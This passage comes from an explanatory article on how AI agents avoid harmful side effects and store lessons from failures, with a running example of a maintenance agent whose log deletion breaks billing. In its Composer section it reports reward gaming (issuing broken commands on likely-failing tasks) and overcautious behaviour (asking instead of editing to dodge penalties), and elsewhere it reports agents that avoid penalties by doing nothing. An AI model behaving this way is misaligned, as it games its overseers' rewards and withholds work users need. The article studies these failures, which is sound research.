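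With a slack of 20, the agent can also consider moving the logs, and it moves them if it has the true penalties or those learned from strict approval. With the penalties learned from lenient approval, it still compresses the logs, because compressing is faster and seems equally harmless to it.

To find the smallest slack that would avoid all harm, the agent removes every harmful action, finds the best remaining plan and subtracts *C*\* from that plan's cost. Here the slack is 25 − 5 = 20 minutes. In the simulations, it was typically within 15% of the main task's expected cost.

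A common alternative is to add the two aims into a single total, as Anand and Saisubramanian do. If one unit of penalty counts as one minute, the totals are 15 for deleting, 17 for compressing and 25 for moving, so the agent deletes the logs. At two minutes per unit it compresses them, and at three it moves them. Someone therefore has to decide how many minutes a failed billing job is worth, whereas with slack they only have to decide how much longer the clean-up may take.

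An agent will use all of its slack if necessary, even for a tiny improvement. If compressing the logs had a true penalty of 0.1, an agent with a slack of 20 minutes would still spend 13 more minutes moving them instead. The published method also applies the limit to each decision separately, allowing each to lose at most (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the agent's discount factor and δ is the slack. With γ at 0.95 and a slack of 20 minutes, that is 1 minute per decision. This keeps the total loss within the limit, but it would rule out moving the logs if the extra 20 minutes came from a single decision to start a slow copy.

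### When every plan does some harm

Suppose another server has no second disk. The agent can only delete the logs or compress them, and both do some harm. When it removes the harmful actions, no plan is left, so the calculation returns an infinite slack, meaning that no amount of extra time would let the agent free the space harmlessly.

A person then has to choose a limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the task's expected cost in their tests. Here that would be 0.75 minutes, which allows only deletion, the more harmful plan. The agent could compress the logs only if the limit were at least 7 minutes.

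The agent frees the space whatever the limit is. If the company considers even slow searches unacceptable, no acceptable plan exists, but the method still returns a plan because it prioritizes the task over avoiding side effects. The researchers intend it for side effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety. They contrast it with a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent stops if it can't avoid the side effects. Stopping would be better for the company in this example, as long as someone dealt with the disk before it filled up.

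### Penalising change before any feedback

A learned penalty has no effect until the agent has some feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian's agent starts by assuming that none of its actions has a bad side effect, so its first harmful action looks as safe to it as any other. Other researchers give the agent a general penalty for disrupting its surroundings, which applies from the start.

The simplest version counts how many facts about the world the agent changes. This discourages careless plans, but it weights every change equally, so the agent would delete one log that billing needs rather than 500 temporary files that nobody wants.

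Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If one of those tasks is producing a bill, the agent would lose some of this reward by deleting the logs. But the reward can encourage the agent to interfere with others. If another program is about to delete its own temporary files, the agent has a reason to stop it, in case a future task involves reading them. To prevent this, the researchers ignore any task that would have been impossible if the agent had followed a default, such as doing nothing. They show that this removes the incentive to interfere when actions have fixed results.

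The choice of future tasks matters too. A maintenance agent that considers only its own work could delete every log and still be able to clean disks tomorrow. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, argues that the agent should explicitly consider how its actions affect others. The billing team's ability to send bills would then count, even though the agent never sends any.

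An agent can also get some clues about people's preferences without asking. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a method by Shah and others that assumes people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. For example, if a company has kept a year of logs on a crowded disk, someone may want them. This is weak evidence, because people may just not have got round to deleting them.

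General penalties are most useful early on, when the agent has little feedback and a mistake could do a lot of damage. Learned penalties are better at separating harmful changes from harmless or helpful ones, and can reflect what a particular user objects to. An agent could start with a general penalty and reduce it for each kind of change that people approve. The agent would be slow at first but would have some protection against harms that nobody had yet pointed out.

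### Effects that the model leaves out

Both kinds of penalty work only if the agent's model can describe the harm. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that this limitation may become a bigger problem when agents learn their models from data. When people build a planning model by hand, they usually write the goal at the same time, so they know which effects the model covers. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains. If it has no term for a side effect, they can't directly tell the agent to avoid it. For example, a model trained only to predict free disk space might leave out which programs read each file, because that doesn't improve the prediction.

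The box-pushing researchers tested a gap like this by removing the type of surface from the agent's description of the world. Feedback then worked poorly, because the same action seemed harmful sometimes and harmless at other times. Suppose half of the agent's examples of pushing the box were on a rug, with a penalty of 10, and half were on bare floor, with a penalty of 0. Without information about the surface, the agent's best single estimate of the penalty is 5 for every push. Going around the rug then looks worse than crossing it, because the detour takes more pushes. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help. One problem that *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists for agents that learn from people is recognising when they have no way to represent what someone is trying to teach them.

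When the agent can't learn about the harm, a person may be able to change the agent's surroundings instead. In another box-pushing test, a simulated helper could choose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. After watching the agent at most five times, the helper found a change that prevented the harm without altering the agent's route. On the server, someone could give billing its own copy of the logs, and the agent could keep deleting the originals without knowing that billing exists.

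Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models, because a general-purpose model might have a large enough vocabulary to represent side effects that the person setting the goal never considered. A planner could then look for them. For this to work, they argue, researchers need to train models to predict more effects than a particular goal requires.

### Feedback for language-model agents

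An agent built on a language model is more likely to be able to describe a side effect, but it still needs to learn which effects people mind. Recent experiments suggest that feedback can help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested one model on coding tasks where the obvious way to help a colleague broke another team's software. The share of harmful edits fell from 43.9% to 25.5% when the agents received reports of failures after earlier edits, and to 20.7% when the reports identified the code responsible.

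Penalties can also fail if the agent learns from nothing else. In one training experiment in *RLVP* (2026), agents received penalties for bad steps but no reward for completing the task, and their success rate fell to zero in every run. An agent can easily avoid penalties by doing nothing. The slack method avoids this problem if the slack is small enough that the agent still has to complete its task.

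An agent can also ask before acting, but this has drawbacks too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested this approach on 115 office tasks by telling agents to confirm changes first. Unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of tasks in which those models met the user's goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent could ask less often if it remembered the answers.

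## What a stored lesson contains

If someone tells the maintenance agent that billing reads the old logs, the agent has to store that answer or ask again on the next server. An agent built on a language model can keep the raw trajectory, write a rule, save a reusable program (an executable skill), or change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

| Form | What the agent would store | How to correct it | What it loses |
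|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw trajectory** | The full record of the clean-up | Add a missing outcome, or delete the record | Little at first, but long records soon fill the context window |
| **Written rule** | A few sentences about what to do before deleting files | Edit or delete the text | Most of the details that show when the rule applies |
| **Executable skill** | A script that looks for programs that read a file before deleting it | Change the code and rerun its tests | The reasons, and any case the code doesn't cover |
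| **Weight change** | Slightly different numbers in the network | Train again, or go back to an earlier version | A lesson that people can read, and sometimes other abilities |

Storing a trajectory takes no extra work, because the agent already records its actions. But the maintenance agent's record ends before billing fails, so unless someone adds the failure, the record looks like a success and the agent may repeat the same actions.

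The agent or a second language model produces a rule by reading one or more trajectories and writing down what to do next time. It has to decide what caused the result and where else the same thing could happen, and any mistake about either ends up in the rule.

A skill does the same thing every time, and a programmer can test it like any other code. But it can fail without warning. If the company moves its job configurations to a new folder, the script may find no jobs that read any of the files and treat them all as safe to delete.

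A weight change takes up no room in the context window, and the agent can use it without looking anything up, but it is the hardest form of lesson to correct. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, people can delete a harmful document from an agent's store, but they have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

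### Three versions of the log lesson

Written out as rules, the three lessons that fit the billing failure might look like this:

- **Too broad:** Never delete log files.
- **Too narrow:** Do not delete the order logs on server 14.
- **About right:** Before deleting any file to free space, search the job configurations and the past year's access records for programs that read it. If there are any, move the file to another disk and leave a link, or ask the program's owner. Reason: on server 14, billing failed an hour after a clean-up and worked again once the logs were back.

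The table shows what each rule would lead the agent to do in three later situations.

| Situation | Too broad | Too narrow | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing reads old logs on server 15 | Keeps them | Deletes them and breaks billing | Moves them |
| No program reads the old logs, and the disk is nearly full | Keeps them, and the disk fills up | Deletes them | Deletes them |
| A monthly report reads old export files | Deletes them and breaks the report | Deletes them and breaks the report | Moves them |

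"Never delete log files" is also too narrow in one way, because it doesn't protect other kinds of file.

The third rule is longer partly because it includes the reason. If billing later stops using log files, an engineer who reads the rule can see that its only example is out of date. The rule still generalises from one failure, so the agent would have to test it to find out whether its scope is right.

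### From Reflexion to ReasoningBank

Three systems from 2023 introduced most of the written forms. A Reflexion agent wrote a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before trying again. ExpeL compared successes and failures across many tasks and drew general rules from them. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working code as skills that it could reuse and combine.

In September 2025, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *REASONINGBANK*, described a memory of written strategies. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The agent goes through five steps for each task:

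1. It finds the past experiences most similar to the new task and adds their memory items to its instructions.
2. It attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the task and the trajectory and labels the attempt a success or a failure, without seeing the correct answer.
4. The system writes new items. From a success it takes a strategy that worked, and from a failure a mistake to avoid.
5. It adds the new items to the memory.

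Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They compared it with an agent that had no memory and another that stored raw successful trajectories.

| Test and model | No memory | Raw trajectories | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WebArena**, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| **WebArena**, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
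| **WebArena**, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
| **SWE-bench Verified**, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| **SWE-bench Verified**, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |

The agents also needed fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average on WebArena fell from 9.7 to 8.3.

The researchers tested whether lessons from failures help an agent on the WebArena shopping tasks. The agent completed 39.0% of the tasks with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Lessons from successes therefore raised the success rate by 7.5 points, and adding lessons from failures raised it by another 3.2. The shopping set has fewer than 190 tasks, so 3.2 points is only about six tasks, and some of that gain could be luck.

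Failures seem to help less when the agent doesn't work out what went wrong. In the same test, adding failures raised the raw-trajectory agent's score only from 40.6% to 41.7%, and lowered the score of an agent that stored workflows from 44.4% to 42.2%. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of raw trajectories. Agents that kept only successful attempts did better on average than agents that kept the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed. The gap was 1.6 or 5.9 points, depending on how the agents managed a full memory. On one set of software bugs, though, keeping the failures helped. The two policies also stored different numbers of attempts, which may explain some of the difference in results.

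ReasoningBank's judge labelled 72.7% of the shopping attempts correctly. When the researchers simulated judges that were right between 70% and 90% of the time, the agent performed about equally well with all of them, and best with perfect labels. The simulated errors were random, but a real judge may keep making the same kind of mistake. It sees only the task and the trajectory, so it would probably label every log deletion a success, and the memory would fill up with advice to delete logs.

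Comparing several attempts at the same task produced better lessons. When the agent made five attempts and the system compared them before writing lessons, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. The maintenance agent could safely make repeated attempts only on copies of a server.

The published system only ever adds items to its memory, so a wrong one stays there until someone removes it.

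### How a wrong rule can come back

Removing a wrong rule may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a feedback loop they call error reproduction, in which a wrong rule shapes later trajectories and the agent then draws the same wrong rule from them. The maintenance agent could fall into it like this:

1. It wrongly blames the billing failure on a network fault and stores the rule "restart the network service after freeing disk space, or billing may fail".
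2. It follows the rule on ten servers where billing doesn't need the old logs, and billing works on all ten.
3. An engineer notices that the rule is wrong and deletes it.
4. The agent reviews its records, finds ten clean-ups in which a restart came before a successful billing run, and writes the rule again.

Wang and colleagues express the chance that one bad rule leads an agent to store another in a single round of rule-writing as *q* × *α* × *η*. Here *q* is the chance that the agent reads records made while a bad rule was in use, *α* is the chance that it then writes a bad rule, and *η* is the chance that it stores that rule. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the overall chance is 0.18. An agent can lower *q* by excluding the affected records, or *η* by checking rules before it stores them.

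### Keeping the records and discarding the advice

The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, anti-persistence, never stores a written rule, which makes *η* zero. The agent keeps its trajectories and their outcomes permanently. For each new task it retrieves similar ones and uses them in one of four ways:

- **None:** it reads the records directly.
- **Imitation:** it extracts patterns of action from successes.
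- **Strategic:** it writes a higher-level plan based on successes.
- **Corrective:** it writes warnings based on failures, with one success for contrast if it has one.

It discards any written advice when the task ends. To choose among the four modes, it usually looks at up to ten similar past tasks and gives each mode a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of past tasks the agent looked at, and *n* is how many of them used the mode. A success earns 1, minus 0.05 if writing the advice took an extra call to the language model. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. The second term favours modes the agent has rarely tried.

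Suppose the maintenance agent finds ten past clean-ups, all equally relevant. It used raw records in four and succeeded in three, so raw records score 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13. It used corrective advice in two and succeeded in both, so corrective advice scores 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. It used each of the other modes twice and succeeded once with each, so they each score 0.99. The agent therefore chooses corrective advice.

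The researchers tested three language models on ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, they froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on unseen tasks. The table gives final success rates in two of the nine settings and the average over all nine.

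| What the agent stored | ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trajectories, with temporary advice** | 54.7% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| **Rules** | 42.7% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| **Trajectories** | 41.6% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| **Both rules and trajectories** | 33.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| **Nothing** | 29.3% | 44.2% | 40.6% |

Anti-persistence did best in seven of the nine settings. On ScienceWorld with Gemma, storing both rules and trajectories scored 2.2 points higher, although anti-persistence's results there varied by more than that between runs. On ALFWorld with Gemma, Reflexion reached 98.0% and anti-persistence 97.3%.

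Anti-persistence also made the fewest calls to the language model, averaging about 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5 for stored trajectories and 10.2 for stored rules.

In a more direct test, agents wrote advice in the same way and differed only in whether they kept it. Those that discarded it did better in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the success rate was 54.7% when the agent discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept it. The agent did better with no memory than with the stored advice. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a much stronger model on these tasks, the difference was only 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. Stored advice may therefore harm capable models less, and the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of both of these.

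Checking the rules first had mixed results. On WebShop, the agent that stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0% when another model, GPT-5.5, vetted each new rule. But when the vetted rules were added to anti-persistence, its score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A system that regularly deleted its least useful rules also did worse than anti-persistence in every setting, although it differed in other ways.

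These results seem to conflict with ReasoningBank's, where stored advice beat stored trajectories. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions for writing advice, and Wang and colleagues didn't test ReasoningBank. Their agents also rewrote stored memories over ten rounds, which gave errors more time to build up. Together, the studies suggest that stored advice can help, but its value depends heavily on which model writes it and how.

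### How strong the evidence for error reproduction is

The tests above show that keeping written advice can hurt, but not that agents copy errors from old advice into new advice. An agent can follow the same bad rule repeatedly without writing it down again. A test on 30 tasks with everyday apps illustrates this direct effect. The agent succeeded in 23% of tasks with no supplied skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones.

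The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules derived from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, on ALFWorld with Llama-4-Scout.

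A correct rule could also get flagged if the agent needs it only for hard tasks. Suppose agents succeed in 30% of tasks that involve moving two objects and 60% of other tasks. A helpful rule about moving two objects would look harmful, and so would later rules drawn from the same tasks, even if they were all correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They did not check these totals against the original logs, and they do not have the number of rules in each group.

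A stronger test would be to plant a rule known to be wrong, let the agent work with it, delete it, and count how often the agent writes it again. A second agent that never had the rule would show how often the same mistake arises by chance. Error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has measured it yet.

Anti-persistence wouldn't remove the risk completely either. Temporary advice still affects what the agent does, and the agent keeps the resulting trajectories. In the network example, the agent could write the restart rule again for each task from the same ten records, leaving no stored rule for an engineer to find.

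### Why new training can erase old abilities

Training the model on its experience avoids stored text, but it can damage what the model already knows. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this problem to 1989 research showing that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

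It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, a tiny model might calculate *a* × old + *b* × log for each file and delete the file if the total is above 0. Here "old" is 1 for an old file and 0 otherwise, and "log" is 1 for a log file and 0 otherwise. At first *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the model deletes every old file.

Someone then trains the model to give old logs a total of −1 instead of 1. Both weights contributed to the error, so ordinary training lowers both equally, to *a* = 0 and *b* = −1. The model now keeps old logs. But its total for old temporary files has also dropped, from 1 to 0, so it no longer deletes them either, even though the training examples included no temporary files.

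One remedy is rehearsal, mixing old examples with the new ones. If the training had included an old temporary file with its original total of 1, the weights would have settled at *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, which gives the right answer for both files. Another remedy is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change while the original ones stay fixed. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that both methods reduce forgetting in language models, and that larger models can forget more. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but couldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

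Written lessons can disappear too if an agent keeps rewriting them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained one small model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that rewrote the model's instructions improved its performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A method that changed the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier predictions left it at or above its starting level on all three tasks. But in a separate test on facts that had changed in Wikipedia, methods of this kind were slow to replace outdated knowledge.

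### Stored records compared with weight changes

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared stored trajectories with weight training on the same 109 tasks, using one small model. Each task was set in a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory or a database. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and only these attempts counted towards its score. It could learn from them afterwards, so the score measured how well earlier tasks prepared it for new ones.

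| What the agent changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 28.8% |
| **Weights only** | 37.0% |
| **Stored trajectories only** | 49.4% |
| **Both** | 51.6% |

These are the best results for each approach. A second way of training the weights did slightly worse than changing nothing, at 27.1%.

The more successful training method makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail with the same reward, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing. The maintenance agent would have the same problem with a single billing failure, because it would have no better attempt to compare with the failure.

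With stored trajectories, the agent needed fewer lookups because it already knew its surroundings, but they also led it to skip checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. In one app task, it had to split a $119 bill equally between four people. It requested $31.25 from each of the other three instead of the correct $29.75, and submitted without reading the requests back. Adding weight training restored many of these checks without bringing back the unnecessary lookups.

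### What deployed systems do

In late 2026, most deployed agents still learn from use through stored text. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already in wide use and weight changes after deployment as a subject of research. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts what will happen once models learn by changing their weights after deployment.

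Patel thinks written notes can't replace learning through practice. In his analogy, a student tries the saxophone once and leaves notes for the next beginner, who does the same. However long this goes on, no beginner will play well on the first try. That seems right for skills that take practice, but a fact like "billing reads these logs" can be passed on in one sentence. Patel also gives the opposing case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he says an agent might not need to change its weights at all if a context window could hold six months of work.

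Some experiments go further than current products. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a model that edited its own weights directly, without training. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the model withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

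The coding company Cursor already updates its deployed Composer model based on how people use it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model on them, checks for regressions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

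Composer also learned two lessons that nobody wanted. The training system originally discarded any attempt with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Neither lesson was stored as a written rule that the engineers could find and delete. They caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they fixed both by changing the rewards.

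Cursor combines feedback from many users into one model, so a fact about one company's billing job would have almost no effect on that model. Jackson and colleagues were still exploring versions for particular organisations. For now, the maintenance agent would have to keep that fact in its own records or rules.

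## Using a lesson in a later decision

A stored lesson changes a decision only if the agent recalls it before committing to an action, recognises that it applies, and gives it enough weight. Kristian Hammond's CHEF (1986), a program that created Sichuan recipes by adapting ones it already had, was an early attempt at recall and recognition. It filed each failure under the features that would have predicted it, so it could check a new order for known problems before choosing a recipe.

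### How CHEF anticipated soggy vegetables

In one of Hammond's examples, someone asks CHEF for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli. CHEF has a recipe for beef with green beans, so it swaps the beans for broccoli and tries the result in a simulated kitchen. The broccoli comes out soggy. CHEF then learns from the failure in four steps:

1. It traces the problem back through its rules about cooking. Meat gives off liquid when it is stir-fried, and a crisp vegetable goes soggy if it cooks in liquid. The recipe put both in the pan together.
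2. It repairs the recipe by stir-frying the beef and broccoli separately and combining them afterwards.
3. It works out what would have predicted the failure. The rules in its explanation apply to any meat and any crisp vegetable, so it files the failure under those two features and stir-frying.
4. It stores the repaired recipe as one that avoids the problem.

When someone later orders a stir-fry with chicken and snow peas, all three features match. CHEF adds "avoid soggy vegetables" to its goals before it looks for a recipe, then adapts the repaired recipe for beef and broccoli. If it had filed the failure under "broccoli", an order for snow peas would not have triggered the warning.

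CHEF's orders contained every predictive feature, but the maintenance agent's alert mentions only a full disk. If the agent filed the billing failure under "files that another program reads", it would recall the lesson only after looking up which programs read the files, which is the check the lesson was meant to prompt. Filing the failure under "about to delete files to free space" would work better. The agent would also recall the lesson on servers where deletion is safe, but each false alarm would need only a quick search.

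### Recall in Continual-ARC

In an agent built on a language model, the surrounding software, called a harness, often selects which stored notes the model sees. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which an agent must find the rule that turns one grid into another. The main test uses each of 25 rules eight times, with a new grid every time, so the agent can't reuse an old answer. A rule typically appears about three times, then disappears for about 30 puzzles.

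The agent loses 1 point for each wrong answer and 1 for each worked example it requests. If it fails to solve a puzzle, it loses the full budget of 16 points. With perfect memory, it would lose no points after its first encounter with each rule.

An agent using GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but its harness showed it only six notes, selected before the puzzle arrived. When a kind of puzzle came up again, the right rule was among the six only 40 of 154 times. That is 26%, close to the 24% expected from drawing six notes at random from a set of 25. Each puzzle came with an identifier, so the harness could have looked up the rule once the puzzle arrived.

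The agent still solved nearly every puzzle, so anyone looking only at its success rate could miss the problem. Once it had met every rule, it used an average of 13.6% of the budget per solved puzzle, compared with 17.5% for the same agent without memory.

A second harness, hermes-agent, running the model GPT-6 Luna, loaded its saved skills on every return, but the skills contained general advice that didn't reduce the agent's spending. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that the agent did worse when its notes named the puzzle, solving 52% of those 46 returns compared with 81% of the other 129. The notes may have misled the agent, or it may have written more notes about the puzzles it found hardest.

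### What Anthropic's agents wrote down

An agent has to choose what to record before it knows what it will need, a difficulty that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines in the company's Claude models. In one test, two models played the video game *Pokémon Red*, where a player earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Each had a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives the results after about 10,000 steps:

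| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Files** | 413 | 10 |
| **Length of notes** | Nearly 1 million characters | About 43,000 characters |
| **Badges** | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7, the older model, often opened a new file for a single battle, item or character. Its notes soon went out of date, and it once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not its money or position, which it could read from the screen.

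This is weak evidence that keeping fewer notes helps. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model played only one game. Fable 5 is also much more capable, so it might have won more badges whatever notes it kept. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, counts nine files instead of ten and reports that memory helped less when Anthropic told models to record only their failures.

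An agent can also recall a note at the right time and be misled by it. In another run, Claude had to cross a cave from west to east. It had wrongly noted that a building by the western entrance was on the eastern side, so when it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell from the same ledge three times and never reached the next city.

The researchers then had the model compare its notes with the exact log of the session, a process they call dreaming. The model found and corrected the mistake, and in a run with the corrected note it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. It could make this correction only because it had also kept the log, which showed where the building was.

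Some models also need to be told to use their notes. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Older models sometimes needed instructions to read their notes, test their assumptions and save what they had confirmed. A harness could load every note automatically so that the model doesn't need to be told to read them, but 杨 reports that too much preloaded material makes a model worse at following instructions.

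### PreFlect criticises a plan before the agent acts

One good time to recall a lesson is after the agent has made a plan but before it has carried out any of it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, built a system that uses past planning errors at this point. It prepares its list of errors in advance:

1. An agent attempts each of a set of practice questions three times.
2. For questions with both successes and failures, a language model compares the attempts and describes the planning mistake that made the difference.
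3. A language model merges these descriptions into general types of error, and the researchers remove any that are too narrow.

Three types of mistake remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. Each is listed with examples of success and failure. Before the agent acts, a reviewer compares its plan with this list, and the agent revises the plan if the reviewer finds a problem. If the agent gets stuck later, it makes a new plan, which the reviewer also checks.

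The researchers tested PreFlect on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve browsing the web, using tools and reasoning over several steps. The table shows results on 165 tasks with the model GPT-4.1.

| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| **Basic agent** | 46.1% |
| **Basic agent with Reflexion, which reflects after a failure** | 49.7% |
| **PreFlect without the list of past errors** | 50.3% |
| **PreFlect without replanning during the task** | 51.5% |
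| **Full PreFlect** | 58.2% |

The full system solved 20 more tasks than the basic agent and 13 more than the version without past errors. The cost of running the model for the whole test rose by about 18%, from $46.31 to $54.48. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 50.3% to 59.4%.

General advice helped here but not in hermes-agent, probably because the two tests needed different kinds of lessons. Forgetting to check a condition can spoil almost any research task, whereas solving a grid puzzle depends on one exact rule. For the maintenance agent, a useful general error to check for might be "the plan deletes something without checking what depends on it".

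PreFlect's reviewer identified a risk in 74% of the plans it examined. Revising a sound plan for a research question usually wastes only a little time. Wang, Cao and colleagues also present PreFlect as a way to avoid irreversible mistakes, such as deleting an important file, but the GAIA benchmark mainly tests whether an agent finds the right answer, so the results don't show how often PreFlect would prevent such a deletion.

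### Giving the lesson enough weight

An agent may recall a relevant lesson and still choose the harmful action because its other advantages seem greater. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, make this comparison explicit. Their agent proposes several actions, predicts what each would lead to, and gives each prediction a penalty from 0 to 100, where lower is better. It then converts the penalties into weights:

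weight of action *k* = exp(−*C*ₖ / λ) / sum of exp(−*C* / λ) over all the actions

Here *C*ₖ is the penalty for action *k*, and λ controls how strongly the agent favours actions with low penalties. The researchers mainly used λ = 10. Suppose the maintenance agent gives deletion a penalty of 20 because deletion is quick. Once the agent remembers the billing failure, it predicts another and raises the penalty to 80.

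| Action | Penalty before | Weight before | Penalty after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 20 | 67% | 80 | Less than 1% |
| **Compress** | 30 | 24% | 30 | 73% |
| **Move** | 40 | 9% | 40 | 27% |

If the lesson had raised the penalty for deleting the logs only to 25, deletion would still have had the highest weight, and the agent would have favoured it despite recalling the lesson.

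Lu and colleagues identify three ways such a decision can go wrong: the agent may never propose the best action, it may mispredict a result, or its final choice may ignore good predictions. Their agent keeps separate memories for each. If nobody has told the maintenance agent that it can move the logs, for example, it won't consider that option just because it has predicted the billing failure perfectly. A language model receives the weights as advice and makes the final choice, so it may not choose the highest-weighted action.

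With the model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, this agent solved 65.7% of household tasks in ALFWorld on a single attempt, compared with 20.1% for a basic agent. With Qwen3.5-9B, it solved 32.2% of science tasks in ScienceWorld, slightly fewer than the basic agent's 34.4%. The basic agent doesn't store experience or compare predicted outcomes, so these differences reflect the combined effect of doing both.

### RobotUse revises a playbook after physical failures

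*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies written lessons to a robot arm. A main agent gives an instruction, such as to pick up a cup, and a second agent uses camera images to choose where and how to grip it. Ordinary software then plans and carries out the movement. Both agents read a shared playbook that records what worked, under what conditions, and what to try differently.

If the gripper slips off a cup because it approached from the side, the second agent reports this to the main agent, which can try again from above. Between attempts at tasks, another model reads the main agent's records and edits the playbook. This editing model might add advice to approach that kind of cup from above, then narrow the advice if a later attempt under a low shelf fails. It doesn't see the second agent's full record, so if the second agent reports only that the grip failed, the lesson about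 direction may be lost.

The robot's control code and the model's weights stay the same throughout, so everything RobotUse learns from a failure is in the playbook.

On 40 simulated tasks, each attempted three times, RobotUse succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts, or 45%. CaP-X, an agent that writes code to control the robot, succeeded in 46 attempts. Lee and colleagues also report that RobotUse improved as it revised its playbook, and that lessons from a real arm helped with later tasks. The comparison with CaP-X doesn't measure that improvement, because the two systems also control the robot differently.

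### Comparing an agent with its memory wiped

Researchers can isolate what an agent has learned by running it twice on the same tasks in the same order, once letting it keep its memory and once wiping the memory before every task. Since the model and tools are also the same, any consistent difference between the runs comes from what the agent remembered.

Lenton and colleagues express the difference as a share of what perfect memory would have saved:

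share learned = (*U*₀ − *U*) / (*U*₀ − *U*\*)

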